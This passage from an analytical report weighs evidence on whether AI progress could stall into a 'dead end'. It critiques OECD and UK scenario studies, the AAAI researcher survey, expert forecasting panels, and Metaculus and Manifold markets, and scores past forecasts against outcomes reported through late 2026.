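Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, but the earlier one describes an unreliable chatbot and the 2026 one, three years later, describes a system that writes nearly all code. The UK government explains in the 2026 study that a 1 marks the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, not an absolute minimum. Even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, and the lowest adoption score still means widespread use.

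This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the officials were reacting to the same improvements that benchmarks and usage figures measure. Their method also allowed a scenario to be chosen for being different from the others, even if it was unlikely. In 2023 they identified five uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed those that were implausible or inconsistent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative.

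A group might leave out a dead end scenario even if it thought a dead end fairly likely, because the scenario would give officials almost nothing to plan for. Aaronson and Barak say that regulation is not very important in their Fizzle world. The lack of a dead end scenario from any group is therefore only slight evidence that informed people think a dead end is improbable. None of the groups gives probabilities for its scenarios, and the OECD and the UK government say so explicitly.

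### The OECD's stall against events

Only one of these stalls, the "Progress Stalls" scenario in the OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, is precise enough to test. In it, frontier models level off soon after 2025, and all nine of the OECD's capability scores stay at the 2s and 3s they had reached by late 2024. The scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly equal to human ability. Adoption continues, and developers keep building applications. In one variation, AI improves only at narrow jobs such as programming, proving theorems and supporting medical diagnosis.

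The paper also puts numbers on the stall, using METR's time horizons at 50% success. It assumes that models will stop at double the length of task they could manage in 2025. For software that was 137 minutes, so the ceiling is 274 minutes, or about four and a half hours, which the paper gives as 4 hours in mid-2030. (At one point the paper also gives 217 minutes for GPT-5, which is probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, since that is 137.)

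Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, according to the UK government's study, METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours, already above the stall's ceiling. These estimates are imprecise, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of the time, ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the ceiling.

The OECD's more optimistic scenarios were also too slow. In "Progress Slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and models reach tasks of two days in mid-2030. METR's best estimate in November 2026 was 27 hours, already more than half of that. In "Progress Continues" the time horizon goes on doubling every seven months:

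h(t) = 137 × 2<sup>t/7</sup>

Here h is the horizon in minutes and t is the number of months since the last observation. The horizon would reach 27 hours (1,620 minutes) after about 3.6 doublings, or 25 months, in the autumn of 2027. Models reached that horizon a year earlier. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the dates are approximate.

In the OECD's stall scenario, AI models can solve mathematics problems that take an expert three hours. In October 2026, however, OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991.

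Hobbs and colleagues argued against their own scenario. They thought that some useful new algorithms would probably appear by 2030, and that more computing power would bring at least small improvements. They kept the scenario because the evidence could not rule it out and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. AI did not stall at its 2025 level. A stall could still begin in 2027 or 2029, but the models available by then would be more useful than those the OECD described, and people would have more reason to keep running them.

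### What the AAAI survey asked

The headline that scientists consider AI a "dead end" is based on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which published it in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

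Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". A researcher who gave that answer could still expect other methods to get further, or think existing models are worth their cost.

The number of people who answered the question behind the 76% is also uncertain. Respondents chose which parts of the survey to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body, and AAAI warns that people who picked a topic are not a random sample. Live Science reported the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents. If the questions on AGI had a similar response rate, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

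A second widely quoted figure has the same fault. Live Science wrote that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that covers this question, reports that 36% of those surveyed, or about 171 people, answered that part. The 79% is therefore about 135 people, or 28% of everyone surveyed. The wording also doesn't separate those who thought the public expected too much of AI from those who thought it expected too little, though in early 2025 most probably meant too much.

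Other parts of the report are more relevant to condition 2. AAAI describes most scientists as pessimistic that anyone will soon solve the problem of AI systems making false statements, which is the premise of Gary Marcus's argument. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that follow explicit logical rules. People with that view expect progress to come from other methods, and a successful switch would end a stall.

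Two contributors to the report gave Live Science their own views. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University expected many of the start-ups to fail but thought some would probably be "wildly successful". Some respondents saw it as a sign of trouble that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

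### Wording, and the newer panels

The dates people give in surveys depend heavily on how the question describes the event. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

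Survey answers also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the answer to a similar survey in 2022. It adds that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction, so nobody can check their calibration.

Forecasting a distant date for advanced AI doesn't necessarily mean expecting progress to stall. Someone who expects machines to do every task in 2047 may expect steady improvement until then, or a decade without progress followed by a breakthrough.

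The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, surveys the same group of experts repeatedly. Its median member expects AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century", so at least half of the panel evidently does not expect a dead end. The experts' forecasts vary widely, though. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

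The panel also asked about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress up to 2030. Members estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match, and the institute presents the results as probabilities. Even the slow version includes considerable progress beyond 2025. Someone who expected no progress could only choose "slow", so we cannot tell from the answers how many members expect a stall.

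The most important question for the dead end scenario is whether firms would still pay to run today's models in ten years if no better ones appeared, and none of these surveys included it. An economist or a company's head of purchasing might answer it better than an AI researcher.

### Forecasts of the five worlds

Two forecasting sites have asked the public which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will come true. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, a prediction market, people trade with play money, and the price of each answer serves as its probability.

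Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve in 2050. When it had 230 forecasters, AI-Fizzle stood at 11.8%. When it had 245, Metaculus displayed only the top three worlds, with the third at 19%. AI-Fizzle was one of the other two, which shared the remaining 26%, so it must have had between 7% and 19%. Manifold has two versions of the question, and both run until 2150.

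| Question | People taking part | Chance of AI-Fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, resolves 2050 | 230 | 11.8% |
| Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* | 77 | 10% |
| Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* | 51 | 20% |
| The same market, later | 55 | 0.7% |
| The same market, later still | 69 | 6% |

None of the options strictly covers a dead end, since even Aaronson and Barak's Fizzle has a significant effect on the world. But the options have to add up to 100%, so a forecaster who expected AI to leave nothing useful would have to put that probability on AI-Fizzle. The 11.8% on Metaculus is therefore a rough upper limit on the probability its forecasters would give a dead end, and most of it presumably reflects milder disappointments.

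The last three rows show that such prices can mean little. The page headers suggest that traders on Manifold had exchanged about 3,275 units of play money when the price was 20%, and about 3,626 when it was 0.7%. If so, about 350 units of trading cut the apparent chance of a fizzle by a factor of almost thirty. The market's creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

A market normally corrects itself because people who spot a wrong price can profit from it. Over a century they have almost no reason to bother. The yearly return on a bet is:

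Return = (q / p)<sup>1/T</sup> − 1

Suppose AI-Fizzle trades at 10% and a trader is sure the right figure is 2%. Betting against it costs 0.90, pays 1 if it wins and, by the trader's estimate, wins with probability 0.98. With 124 years to wait, the expected return is 0.07% a year. Even if the market resolved in 2050, the return would be less than 0.4% a year, and almost any savings account pays more. The creator of Manifold's other version says that both 2050 and 2150 are "too late for profit-seeking bets". One user explained that people buy to sell later at a higher price, which makes the price a guess about other people's opinions.

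It is also unclear what would count as a fizzle. Manifold describes the option as AI that "doesn't have a huge impact", and its moderators are to decide in 2150 based on their own opinion. One user asked whether a world war that ended AI research would qualify. Two forecasters who expected the same future could give different probabilities because they read the label differently.

### How past forecasts turned out

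Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

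Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

The revenue forecast matters more to the dead end scenario than the mathematics score, because revenue measures what customers pay. Forecasters with good records on other questions underestimated how much firms and individuals would spend on AI, even as prices fell.

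The panel's question about Millennium Prize Problems also has an answer now, since the Riemann hypothesis is one of them and its proof with AI came in November 2026. The usual way to score a forecast of this kind is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)<sup>2</sup>

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The experts who said 81% score 0.04, and those who said 30% score 0.49. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. One question isn't enough to show that the first group has better judgement, but the error is in the same direction as the ones Todd found.

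The study of 914 AI companies that Huxiu published seems to contradict this, since most of its predictions that gave a date had not come true. But those were public statements, often by people raising money for what they predicted, and many were about self-driving cars or came from Elon Musk. Todd's forecasts were about test scores and sales over a year or two, and mostly came from people with nothing to sell. Promoters have tended to expect machines that must work safely on a street too soon, while outsiders have lately expected advances in software later than they came.

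This record is of limited use for predicting a ten-year stall. AI progress sped up during the 18 months that Todd scored, and anyone who extends an earlier trend through such a period will forecast too little progress. Extending the trend into the first years of a stall would produce forecasts that are too high. Superforecasters underestimated the speedup, and nothing in their record suggests that they, or anyone else, would foresee a stall.
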